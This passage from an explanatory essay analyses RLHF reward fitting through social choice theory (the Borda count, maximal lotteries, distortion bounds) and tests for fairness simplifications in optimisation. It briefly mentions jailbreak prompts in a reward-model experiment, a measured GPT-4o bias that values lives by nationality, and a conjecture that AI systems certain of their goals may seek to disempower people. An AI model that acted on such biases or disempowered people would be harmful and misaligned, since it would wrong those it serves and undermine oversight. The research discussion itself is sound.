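Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

This is convenient in two ways. Each answer gets a single number, so the reward model can score answers that no labeller has seen, and reinforcement learning needs exactly that kind of signal. The loss, which measures how badly the rewards fit the labels, is also convex in the rewards. It is shaped like a bowl, so there is normally one best fit, apart from adding the same constant to every reward. (A neural network that has to produce the rewards loses that guarantee, but engineers can still train it by standard methods.)

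The formula is convenient because it treats everyone as the same person. If 55% of labellers prefer one answer and 45% prefer another, it gives the same result whether they form two firmly opposed camps or are all nearly indifferent. Gölz and colleagues describe the result as a reward for a "mythical" user, who resembles the representative agent of macroeconomics.

### Why the reward follows a Borda count

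Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the fit does when people disagree. Take one prompt, unlimited data, and every pair of answers compared equally often. Let $P(a \succ b)$ now be the share of people who actually prefer $a$ to $b$. The best rewards minimise

$$L = -\sum_{a \neq b} P(a \succ b)\,\log \sigma(r_a - r_b)$$

At the bottom of the bowl, the slope in every direction is zero. Setting the derivative with respect to $r_a$ to zero gives

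$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

The right-hand side is the answer's Borda count, which is the sum, over all other answers, of the share of people who prefer $a$ to that answer. The left-hand side is the formula's prediction of that sum. Of two answers, the one with the higher reward has the higher predicted sum, because it does better against every third answer and beats the other more than half the time. So ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament scores.

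Suppose 55% of labellers rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 | −0.99 |

B gets the highest reward, although most labellers think A is the best of the three. The fitted formula predicts that 63% of people would choose B over A, but only 45% do. No set of three rewards can match all three percentages, and the fit puts B above A because this brings its prediction for B against C closer to the actual 100%.

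### A fault or a reasonable compromise?

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues regard this as a fault. In their example, three out of five people name blue as their favourite colour, yet red wins the Borda count by 7 to 6. They argue that a model should return what the majority prefers.

There is still a good case for B, because no labeller ranks it last, whereas 45% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that favours broad acceptability over narrower but stronger support. Its critics complain that this favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

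Whether B does more good depends on how strongly people feel. Say the majority gets a benefit of 1 from A, and the minority gets 1 from B and nothing from A. B then has the higher average as long as the majority gets more than about 0.18 from it. If the minority gets only 0.1 from B, the labels are the same, but the majority would have to get more than about 0.92 from B for B to have the higher average.

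Borda in effect treats the number of answers ranked between two others as a sign of how strongly someone prefers one to the other. The minority puts C between B and A, so its preference for B over A moves the totals further than the majority's preference for A. This is weak evidence of strong feeling, since C is on the list only because a language model happened to generate it. Without C, A beats B by 55 to 45. Paraphrases can change the result too. If the list contained eight near-copies of A, and people were evenly split between the copies, A would overtake B again. Halpern and colleagues note that language models produce such near-duplicates all the time. A weighted version of the loss can reduce their influence, but somebody has to define how similar two answers must be to count as one.

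Labellers can also exploit the rule. If the 55% falsely claimed to like B least, the counts would be 1.10 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.90 for B, and A would win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that people who understand the rule could influence its result by choosing which comparisons to provide, as well as how to label them.

The harm is easiest to see when the stakes are unequal. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, the US government's aid for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention them less. Suppose 80 of every 100 students each lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information and the other 20 each gain 50. Showing it produces a net gain of 920 units but loses the vote by 80 to 20. Because everyone has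 one vote, a unit of benefit to a poorer student counts a fiftieth as much as a unit to a richer one. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn, however, that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

A developer who wanted compromise answers could reasonably choose Borda, but it is unlikely that many did. Companies were already training chatbots this way by December 2023, when Siththaranjan and colleagues published their result for RLHF. Developers seem much more likely to have ended up with these weights because the method was tractable.

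### When the fit is not a Borda count

The result assumes that labellers compare every pair equally often. If they compare A with B and A with C equally often, but B with C less than an eighth as often as either of those pairs, A gets the highest reward. Whoever chooses the pairs can therefore change which option gets the highest reward, even if everyone's preferences stay the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward does rank answers by average benefit if people's disagreements are the same kind of random scatter around the average for every answer. This condition is plausible when labellers are judging which of two summaries reads better. It fails in the Pell Grants example, because a small group has far more at stake in one answer than in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method that outputs one fixed score per answer can always recover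 the order of average benefits from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

A real reward model also has to score every answer with the same parameters, so it can't give each answer whatever reward fits best. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a linear reward model, which adds up weighted features of an answer, can't reproduce the Borda count in general. Halpern and colleagues explain that it can even violate unanimity by giving an answer a lower reward than another that every labeller likes less. This happens when the features that separate the two answers matter more for fitting other comparisons.

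The number of labels per pair matters too. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, consider the common case in which only one person judges each pair. They prove that the fit then passes two standard tests from voting theory:

- Condorcet consistency: if one answer wins its comparison with every other, it gets the highest reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the results of all the comparisons form a ranking, the rewards reproduce it.

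The fit satisfies neither majority consistency, which requires an answer that most people rank first to win, nor Pareto optimality, which requires the rewards to match any preference that everyone shares.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the "majority" on each pair is one person. If a different random labeller judges each pair in the example above, A comes first about 30% of the time and B 45% of the time. In the remaining 25%, the labels form a cycle and all three answers tie. If a single labeller judges all three pairs, that person's ranking decides the result, so A comes first 55% of the time. A reward model also learns from many similar prompts at once, which probably moves the result back towards a Borda count. Xiao and colleagues call the consistency "largely incidental", since developers use one label per pair to save money.

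Developers who collect several labels per pair often keep only the majority's choice. Fitting Bradley–Terry to those labels gives the Copeland rule, which ranks each answer by how many others it beats. If A beats two answers, B beats one and C beats none, A comes first. The rule follows the majority, but it treats a 55% majority the same as a unanimous one.

### Four alternatives and what they give up

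**Maximal lotteries.** A developer can skip the single reward and choose a probability for each answer directly. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that no other set can beat. If you draw one answer from it and one from any other set, people prefer the maximal lottery's answer at least as often as the other. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that a family of training methods called Nash learning from human feedback approximates maximal lotteries. These methods train a language model to do as well as possible against the strongest rival model, typically by playing it against versions of itself.

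The advantage is clearest when preferences are circular. If a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of rewards can represent all three majorities, but the maximal lottery gives each answer a probability of one-third. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that there can be a clear winner even when preferences contain a cycle, because one answer may beat all the others while those others form the cycle.

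The lottery gives a clear winner a probability of 1, so in the 55–45 example the model always gives A and the minority never gets the answer it prefers. The lottery is also unstable near a tie. If support for A fell from 50.1% to 49.9%, the model would switch from always giving A to always giving its rival.

**Population-proportional alignment.** Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want a model to give each answer roughly as often as people rank it first. Pairwise comparisons don't reveal those shares exactly, but they set a ceiling on each one. If 45% of people prefer B to A, at most 45% can have B as their favourite. Kim and colleagues set each answer's ceiling at the lowest share of people who prefer it in any comparison, then make its probability proportional to that ceiling. In the example, the ceilings are 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and 0 for the third answer, so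 A appears 55% of the time and B 45%, which matches the true shares.

The match isn't always so good. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee every answer more than $2/M$ of its fair share, where $M$ is the number of answers. They also prove that no rule can both guarantee every group's favourite some fraction of its share and always pick an answer that beats all the others.

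They tested the method on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people. RLHF's recommendation beat a randomly chosen film in 78% of comparisons and Nash learning's in 77%, but both gave at least one group's favourite no chance. The proportional method won 60% and gave every film at least 49% of its fair share. A setting lets developers move between the two extremes. When they fine-tuned a small language model on general instructions, the differences were much smaller, partly because another language model had to estimate which group each answer suited.

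Proportional answers make sense for film recommendations and perhaps for opinions, but much less when one answer is correct, because a model that repeats a popular mistake in proportion to its popularity is wrong more often. The method also considers only first choices, so it ignores that the majority in the example finds B acceptable.

**Group-wise maximin rewards.** This approach fits a separate reward for each group of people and applies the minimum rule to the groups' scores. If each group in the example scored its favourite answer 1, its second choice 0.5 and its last 0, the best policy would give A a third of the time and B two-thirds, for an average score of 0.67 in both groups. The policy would be the same if the minority were 5% of people instead of 45%.

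Someone has to define the groups first, and Kim and colleagues object that developers often don't know who belongs to which group. The Bradley–Terry formula creates another difficulty because it depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards fits the labels equally well but makes that group look much better off, so a developer can't say which group has the lowest score without choosing a zero point for each group. Counting Cal's years in months similarly changed who looked worst off.

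**Modelling hidden context.** Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but isn't in the data, such as the labeller's income or the instructions they were following. Their method estimates a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single reward, and a wide range is a sign that people disagree.

They tried it on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They then looked at "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. One version of the new method cut that to 13% when it judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, though its accuracy in picking the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts fell from 68% to 66%. The improvement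 depended on this cautious scoring. When the same version used the average of the range, it preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time, more often than the ordinary model.

Judging an answer by the bottom of the range gives most of the weight to the people who like it least. That is sensible for instructions on making weapons, but it could suppress a useful answer because a few people strongly dislike it. The range also shows that people disagree but not who they are, so a developer would still have to find out whether the unhappy minority is poor students or people who want help with a crime.

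The table applies each rule to the 55–45 example, ignoring the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point.

| Rule | How often each answer appears | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Borda (standard RLHF) | B always | The majority's first choice |
| Copeland (majority-vote labels) | A always | The size of the majority |
| Maximal lottery | A always | Any share for the minority |
| Population-proportional | A 55%, B 45% | Consistent answers, and second choices |
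| Group minimum | A 33%, B 67% | The sizes of the groups |

Modelling hidden context isn't in the table because it depends on how much risk the developer will accept.

### How much benefit can be lost

Distortion measures how much benefit people could lose when the strength of their preferences is unknown. It is the worst-case ratio of the average benefit people would get from the best possible policy to the average they get from the trained one. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the model could deliver only half the achievable benefit.

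Gölz and colleagues assume that each person's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry curve with their own benefits in place of a shared reward:

$$P_i(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[u_i(a) - u_i(b)]\big)$$

Here $u_i(a)$ is person $i$'s benefit from answer $a$, and a larger $\beta$ means people choose their preferred answer more reliably. At $\beta = 5$, someone with the strongest possible preference picks their favourite 99.3% of the time.

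If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 2.5 at $\beta = 5$. To see why, imagine that about 9% of people get a benefit of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the others. Everyone else gets nothing from the special answer and 0.04 from each of the others. The special answer does about 2.5 times as much good on average, yet it wins only half of its comparisons, so it looks no better than the rest. The curve flattens out, which means that someone who cares 25 times as much has nowhere near 25 times the influence on the labels.

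Nash learning achieves this best possible guarantee, but RLHF does worse. Even with no restriction on how far training can move the model from its starting point, RLHF's worst case is above 2.5 at $\beta = 5$ and could be as high as 6.4. In practice developers restrict this movement, and the worst case then grows exponentially with $\beta$. It can be unbounded if the two answers in each pair are chosen in a correlated way.

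The exponential case arises when most comparisons involve an answer the model can hardly ever give. Fitting the reward then mainly improves accuracy for that answer, and may score wrongly the two answers the model can actually choose between. Nash learning avoids this because it compares the policies the model is allowed to follow.

These are constructed worst cases, so they don't show that ordinary chatbots waste most of the benefit they could provide. Limiting everyone's benefit to between 0 and 1 is also a value assumption, because it caps how much any one person's needs can count. Still, Nash learning's guarantee holds however developers sample the pairs, so Nash learning is the safer choice for a developer who cares about average benefit and can't control which pairs labellers see.

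A model can do well on average and still serve one group badly. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the best possible guarantee to many groups, even if the groups overlap. Their method keeps a separate policy for each group during training and combines the policies of all the groups a user belongs to, so the model can give different answers to different users. The guarantee is looser for smaller groups because they supply fewer comparisons.

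Brodkey and colleagues tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They turned the ratings into one comparison per person for training and measured the benefit with held-back ratings. They grouped people by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home, and included everyone together as a sixth group.

| Method | Average distortion for the worst-off group |
|---|---|
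| Group-specific answers | 1.08 |
| Serving the coffees at random | 1.12 |
| The same method with no group information | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

The methods that chose a single policy for everyone raised the overall average but left several groups worse off than a randomly chosen coffee would have. Random choice did much worse in a second test, where a language model playing different characters rated six explanations of why the sky is blue, two of which were wrong. Random choice scored 1.74 (lower is better), compared with 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.07 for group-specific answers.

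The results are encouraging, although the researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at a sample of the ratings. Group-specific answers also require information about each user's group memberships, which users may not want to reveal. Halpern and colleagues warn that a model tailored to each user could reinforce that user's existing views.

Asking labellers for a little more information may be easier. With one comparison per person, a population indifferent between two answers looks the same as one evenly and bitterly divided. Halpern and colleagues cite two studies showing that, if preferences have a fairly simple structure, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people and how common each type is. A developer could then maximise the sum, product or minimum of people's benefits. The time a person takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they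 feel. So the missing data are less of an obstacle here than they were for the liver score, where statisticians had to wait years for patients' survival records.

### Exchange rates between lives

Language models can also show weights that nobody specified and no labeller voted on. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for these weights by making the model itself choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in different countries. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, using a close relative of the Bradley–Terry formula. Economists similarly infer weights from the decisions of public programmes.

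For each country, they fitted a curve of the form

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

where $N$ is the number of lives saved. Comparing two countries' curves gives an exchange rate between their lives. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life.

That figure is alarming, but it is sensitive to small errors. If two countries' curves have the same slope $a$, the exchange rate is $e^{(b_1 - b_2)/a}$. When a model's choices depend little on the number of lives, $a$ is small, so even a slight leaning towards one country produces an enormous ratio. Doubling $a$ while keeping the leaning the same would reduce the ratio from 10 to about 3. Forcing a choice adds to the problem. A model that treats all lives as equal cannot show this in its answer to a single question, and a habit of favouring certain words could be mistaken for a preference.

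Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the cultural preferences they measured in leading models were unstable across different ways of presenting the questions. The ten-to-one ratio is therefore better evidence that GPT-4o treated nationalities differently in this test than of how much it valued anyone's life. The ratio is also a poor guide to the models of late 2026, which were trained differently. A hospital or aid agency that wanted a model to help rank cases would learn more by changing only the nationality in its own case files and checking whether the ranking changed.

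## Tests for a defensible simplification

Changing the nationality in a case file is a useful test even for a specifier who doesn't know the right weights, and so are six other tests. They help to show whether a simple objective is good enough to keep.

### Is the fairer objective really intractable?

When the person choosing an objective says a fairer one is intractable, others can check whether that is true. *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) sorts 19 fairness criteria by the kind of mathematical problem each one creates.

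| Type of problem | Number of criteria | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 11 | The minimum; the Gini index | Software solves these extremely well |
| Convex or concave | 3 | The product | Moderate |
| Mixed-integer linear | 4 | Protecting the worst off until the cost to others gets too high | Harder, but good software exists |
| Nonconvex mixed-integer | 1 | Equal shares of correct selections in two groups | Possibly insuperable |

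A linear problem, in which the objective and constraints are all weighted sums, can be used to maximise the lowest benefit anyone receives. The minimum doesn't look like a weighted sum, because it depends on who is worst off, so the modeller adds a variable $m$, requires $m \le u_i$ for every person $i$, where $u_i$ is that person's benefit, and maximises $m$. At the solution, $m$ equals the lowest benefit.

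The table assumes linear constraints and divisible resources, such as money or fuel. If each patient either gets a treatment or doesn't, a linear problem becomes a mixed-integer one, and the product rule can be quite hard to solve. This is why maximising the minimum is easy with money but NP-hard with indivisible items. Even so, the mixed-integer models in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* took from a fraction of a second to 18 seconds to solve realistically sized problems in health care and disaster preparation.

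The practical test is to write down the fairer objective, run it on a real case with standard software, and compare the running time with the deadline. An overnight run is fast enough for an annual budget but not for dispatching ambulances. A failed run is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better formulation might have worked.

This test covers only computing. Chen and Hooker's formulas start from known benefits, and software can't supply income data that nobody has collected. When the complaint is about missing data, the specifier needs to find out what the data would cost and whether rougher records would be enough.

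### Does the ranking survive other reasonable weights?

The sum, the product and the minimum belong to one family, the $p$-means:

$$M_p(u) = \left(\frac{u_1^p + u_2^p + \dots + u_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

At $p = 1$ the power mean is the average, which ranks options the same way as the sum. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the $n$th root of the product, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum. Lower values of $p$ give more weight to people who have less. Plan X gives Ana, Ben and Cal 10, 10 and 1 healthy years, and Plan Y gives them 6 each.

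| $p$ | Rule | Plan X | Plan Y | Weight of Cal's next year under X, compared with Ana's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum | 7.00 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | – | 5.96 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0 | Product | 4.64 | 6 | 10 |
| −1 | – | 2.50 | 6 | 100 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 1.00 | 6 | All of it |

The winner changes at about $p = 0.52$, where another year for Cal counts about three times as much as another year for Ana. A committee can use the plain sum if it is sure the right ratio is below three, and the product or the minimum, whichever is easier, if it is sure the ratio is above three. If it is unsure whether the ratio is above or below three, no simple rule is safe.

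If the plans distributed income instead of healthy years, Acland's $\varepsilon$ would equal $1 - p$. His estimates of 1.2 to 2.0 would put $p$ between −0.2 and −1, well inside the range where Y ranks first.

With more than two options, whoever specifies the objective needs to know how many different options score best across the whole range of $p$. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) defines an $\alpha$-approximate portfolio as a set of policies that contains, for every $p$ up to 1, at least one policy scoring at least $\alpha$ times the best possible. Plan Y is such a portfolio on its own, with $\alpha$ of about 0.86. It scores best at every $p$ below 0.52, and even under the sum it scores six-sevenths as much as X.

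Their algorithm starts close to the minimum and finds the best policy there. It raises $p$ for as long as that policy is sure to stay within the limit, finds the best policy for the new $p$, and repeats this until it reaches the sum. With ARMMAN's health-call data, one policy achieved at least 92% of the best score at every $p$, two achieved 98%, and seven achieved practically 100%. In a simulation of aid for 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster, one policy reached 71%, two reached 90%, and four reached 99.8%. No portfolio in their experiments had more than ten policies.

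Those percentages compare each portfolio with the best of a fixed set of already trained policies, so a better policy outside the set would lower them. In the health-call example, the minimum is also taken over social groups rather than individual women. Computing is a smaller worry, because although the seven-policy portfolio required solving 69 optimisation problems, a quicker method required only seven and still reached 99%. *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location* (2025) proves that small portfolios also exist for costs. For rules ranging from minimising the total cost to minimising the largest single cost, the number of solutions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of parties.

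A critic could object that robustness over a narrow range of weights proves little. Analysts who try only $p = 0.8$, $0.9$ and $1$ will find X wins every time. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible, and a narrow range of weights is a strong assumption. It is better to publish the switching point, here a factor of about three, and let readers decide which side of it they are on.

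Varying $p$ across its full range doesn't test the other choices in the formula. If the formula leaves Cal out, X wins at every $p$, so a specifier also has to vary who is included and what unit is counted.

### Is the loss bounded?

A specifier who settles for an easier problem should know how much worse the answer could be. A true relaxation provides that information. For a problem that maximises a score, it has to meet two conditions:

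- Every solution that the original problem allows is also a solution to the easier one.
- The easier problem never gives any of those solutions a lower score than the original does.

The best score in the easier problem is therefore at least as high as the best score in the original.

Suppose a clinic has $10,000. Treating Finn costs $6,000 and adds 9 healthy years, while treating Gita or Hugo costs $5,000 and adds 6. A quick rule that always picks the most years per dollar chooses Finn and then can't afford anybody else. The relaxation allows the clinic to treat fractions of patients. It could then treat Finn and four-fifths of Gita, for a total of 13.8 years. Nobody can treat four-fifths of a patient, but no real plan can beat 13.8, so the quick rule's 9 years must be at least 65% of the best possible. (The best real plan treats Gita and Hugo for 12 years, so the true figure is 75%.)

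An approximation algorithm comes with a similar guarantee in advance. It runs in a manageable time, and its designers have proved that its answer always scores within a fixed factor of the best. Laufer and colleagues warn that people who use such methods without checking the factor may end up far from the best answer without knowing it. A guarantee proved for convex problems also may not hold for nonconvex ones. Laufer and colleagues especially criticize developers who solve a relaxed problem and call the result "optimal" without mentioning the relaxation.

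Fairness requirements are a common place for guarantees to disappear. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, studied classifiers that give each person a score and accept anyone who scores above zero. One common requirement, demographic parity, is that two groups have equal acceptance rates. The gap between them is

$$\text{DDP} = P(f(x) > 0 \mid \text{group 1}) - P(f(x) > 0 \mid \text{group 2})$$

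where $f(x)$ is the person's score. Acceptance jumps from no to yes as a score crosses zero, and the usual training methods can't handle jumps. Several popular methods therefore replace acceptance with the score itself, which means that they equalise the groups' average scores.

Suppose group 1 has nine applicants who score 1 and one who scores −9, while group 2 has nine who score −1 and one who scores 9. Both averages are zero, so the classifier satisfies the relaxed requirement, yet it accepts 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 2. The easier problem also isn't strictly a relaxation, because it rules out classifiers with equal acceptance rates if their average scores differ. Solving it therefore gives the specifier no guaranteed bound on the best value achievable in the original problem.

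Lohaus and colleagues also tested two methods of this kind on six real datasets, with the relaxed gap set to zero. The methods often left the groups with very different acceptance rates, especially when the classifier was flexible enough to satisfy the requirement by changing a few people's scores by a large amount.

The SearchFair method still trains with a convenient convex function, but measures the real gap between the groups after each round. It starts with one setting that favours group 1 and another that favours group 2, then repeatedly halves the interval between them. Under fairly mild conditions the real gap changes continuously, so some setting in between makes it zero. SearchFair got close to zero on every dataset. On Adult, a standard set of census records, it did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer, which is fair in this narrow sense but not very useful.

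Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, attribute these failures largely to people with extreme scores, like the applicants at −9 and 9. A replacement function that stays between 0 and 1 limits their influence. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, use a symmetrical function of this kind. If its value for every person is within $\gamma$ of 0 or 1, and the relaxed gap is at most $\epsilon$, the real gap is at most $\epsilon + \gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0.02 and $\epsilon$ is 0.03, the acceptance rates can differ by at most five percentage points. Each training run takes slightly more computation, but developers save more than that on tuning.

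A bound that holds on the training data may not hold for next year's applicants. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) found that strict parity requirements can leave many people with scores so close to zero that tiny changes reverse the decisions about them, and parity breaks down on new data. Convenient functions can still work well. In *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020), a model predicted which customers of a Portuguese bank would open a term deposit, and the trade-off between overall error and the worst group's error looked much the same whether error was measured with a convenient function or by counting mistakes. Anyone with a trained classifier can calculate the real gap directly, so a developer has little excuse for reporting only the relaxed one.

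### Who bears the error?

A guarantee about a total allows the whole loss to fall on one person. Plan X gives Ana and Ben 10 healthy years each and Cal 1, for a total of 21. A plan that gives either Ana or Cal one year less adds up to 20, about 95% of X's total. Ana would lose a tenth of her healthy years, while Cal would have none left.

The specifier should therefore break the loss down by group and ask how well off each group already was. Khatti and colleagues' results for the Adult dataset provide an example. When they added a second fairness requirement to their classifier, accuracy fell from 76% to 69% for men, but only from 92% to 89% for women. Men earn more in these data, so most of the extra mistakes fell on the better-off group.

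Maximising a score can also make errors worse. Laufer and colleagues describe a famous method for choosing investments that did worse in practice than human judgement, and even than splitting the money equally. The assets with the highest estimated returns also had the largest errors in their estimates, so the method kept choosing assets whose returns had been overestimated. A formula that picks patients by predicted benefit has the same weakness, because it favours those whose benefit it overestimates. If a group's records understate its needs, as costs did for Black patients in the American health algorithm, its members are repeatedly passed over.

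The simplification may have been made because the data needed for this check were missing. A specifier can still examine a few hundred cases by hand, which costs much less than collecting the information for everybody. The choice of groups is another weakness, since a loss that looks evenly spread between men and women may fall entirely on poor women.

A specifier who counts every healthy year equally would reject the idea that a loss is worse when it falls on someone who is already badly off. They still have a reason to look for patterns in who is affected by a simplification's errors, because errors that always hit the same people build up over many decisions, while random ones tend to even out.

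### Can someone revise the choice later?

A rough objective is easier to defend if somebody is going to replace it. That requires a named person with the authority to change it, a date or event that triggers a review, and a system that records the data a better objective would need. Without these, a temporary assumption can easily become permanent.

The way developers write a requirement also affects how easily others can change it. Khatti and colleagues compared an explicit limit, such as requiring one group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the other's, with a penalty for unfairness during training. Tightening the limit had a predictable effect. Strengthening the penalty didn't always reduce unfairness, and finding the right strength took a lot of trial and error. A future committee could revise the explicit limit by changing one number it understands.

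More data won't necessarily correct a bad objective. Laufer and colleagues give the example of PredPol, software that used past crime records to recommend where police should patrol. Police then found more crime in the places they were already watching, and the new records seemed to confirm the original recommendations. A system like this has to collect some data that pursuing its objective wouldn't produce, for example by sending a few patrols to randomly chosen areas.

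Later decisions can also make an earlier one hard to change. A transit authority might fix the number of carpool lanes and then set its tolls to suit them, although each choice affects the other. By the time somebody questions the number of lanes, changing it would mean revising tolls that the budget depends on.

The prospect of revision doesn't help people who lose out in the meantime. It is a much better defence of a timetable that a city can change next month than of a rule for allocating organs, because nobody can take back a transplant. People also can't plan around a rule that keeps changing. But as software improves, a specifier should at least repeat the first test from time to time.

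### Would the people affected accept it, knowing the alternatives?

Few people have an opinion about the right value of $p$, but most can say something useful about outcomes, so it helps to show them a small portfolio of policies. Kim and colleagues present three policies for the health calls and chart how each would affect women of different ages and levels of education. Staff could discuss those charts with the women. An overall score wouldn't be enough, because two policies can score almost the same and still help different people. Laufer and colleagues point out that the right choice is sometimes to refuse a technological tool, so the alternatives should include doing without the formula.

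Acceptance needs to mean more than winning a vote, because Ana and Ben would each get more from Plan X and would outvote Cal two to one. One alternative is to ask people to choose before they know which person they will be. Plan X then offers an average of seven years, with a one-in-three chance of getting only one year, while Plan Y offers six years for certain. People's answers will reflect how they feel about risk as well as what they think is fair, so this test is only a rough guide.

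Another test is to give Cal the actual reason for the choice and ask whether someone in Cal's position could accept it. "Nothing else would run on our computers" might be acceptable if it were true, but it would be insulting if the fairer rule took only 18 seconds to run.

Some of the people affected, such as infants and people not yet born, can't take part. Others may accept a poor deal because they have learned to expect one. Somebody has to speak for them, preferably somebody who gains nothing from the answer.

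### When the weights stay unsettled

When the ranking of options changes within the range of weights that reasonable people defend, and the decision can't wait, minimax regret is one way to choose. For each option, the decision-maker works out the most it could fall short of the best option under any of those weights, then picks the option for which that shortfall is smallest.

Manski recommends minimax regret for uncertainty about facts, such as which of two medical treatments works better. He and Aleksey Tetenov prefer it to the usual statistical tests, which limit how often doctors make a mistake but don't account for how much harm the mistake does. The same arithmetic works when the unknown is a weight. Plan X's largest regret is 5, under the minimum, where it scores 1 and Plan Y scores 6. Plan Y's largest regret is 1, under the sum, where it scores 6 and Plan X scores 7. Minimax regret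 chooses Plan Y because its largest regret is smaller.

The result depends on the scale. A $p$-mean score is the number of years that would be equally good if everyone had the same, so regrets at different values of $p$ are at least in the same unit. If the committee had used the raw product, its gap of 116 would have outweighed the regrets under the other rules. The result also depends on the range of $p$. If the committee is sure that Cal's next year should count no more than about seven and a half times as much as Ana's, the largest regret for X drops below 1 and X wins instead.

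Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, goes further and argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have a single, certain objective at all. He draws on the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who proved that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy several principles that most people find compelling. A version with four imaginary worlds shows the problem:

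1. A million people each have a welfare of 100.
2. The same million have 101, and another 99 million people have lives worth living at a welfare of 1. This seems no worse than World 1.
3. A hundred million people all have a welfare of 2. The total is the same as in World 2 and everyone is equal, so this seems at least as good.
4. A hundred million people all have a welfare of 3, which is clearly better than World 3.

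World 4 must then be better than World 1. Yet many people think World 1, where everyone flourishes, is at least as good as World 4, where a vast population has lives barely worth living. The four judgements form a cycle, so an objective that ranks every world must violate at least one of them.

Eckersley suggests two alternatives. The first is a partial order, which lets a system treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable. He proves that at least two judgements in any such circle must then be uncertain. The second assigns a probability to each judgement. Suppose each of the four judgements has a probability of at most $q$ of being wrong. The first three are then all correct with a probability of at least $1 - 3q$. Whenever they are, the fourth is wrong, so $q \ge 1 - 3q$ and $q$ is at least 25%. For a circle of $n$ judgements, the minimum is $1/n$.

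A system with uncertain objectives still has to act. Under one of Eckersley's rules, it takes the option most likely to be best if that option leads the next by a set margin, and otherwise asks a person. If a committee were 60% confident that Y is better than X and the margin were 30 percentage points, the system would refer the choice to someone. It could also wait, choose at random or search for a better option. Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal, and waiting can be the worst when a patient is dying.

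Eckersley's rule also ignores how much is at stake. It treats a 60% chance that Y is better the same way whether Y would be slightly better or enormously better. Minimax regret considers the stakes but ignores probability, so an unlikely set of weights has as much influence as a likely one. It seems the better choice when nobody can put credible probabilities on the weights, while Eckersley's rule seems better when a person is available to take over. Eckersley also conjectures, but doesn't prove, that powerful AI systems with uncertain goals would usually have less reason to disempower others than systems that were certain of their goals.

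### Values in the tests themselves

All six tests rely on value judgements to some degree. Somebody has to decide which weights are reasonable, how large a loss is tolerable, who counts as worse off and whose acceptance matters. A specifier who wanted to keep a convenient objective could choose the answers that favoured it.

That is a weakness, but the tests usually require a smaller judgement than the original problem did, such as whether Cal's next year should count more or less than three times as much as Ana's. People with very different values can also check the figure of three, which makes it harder for the specifier to hide a convenient answer.

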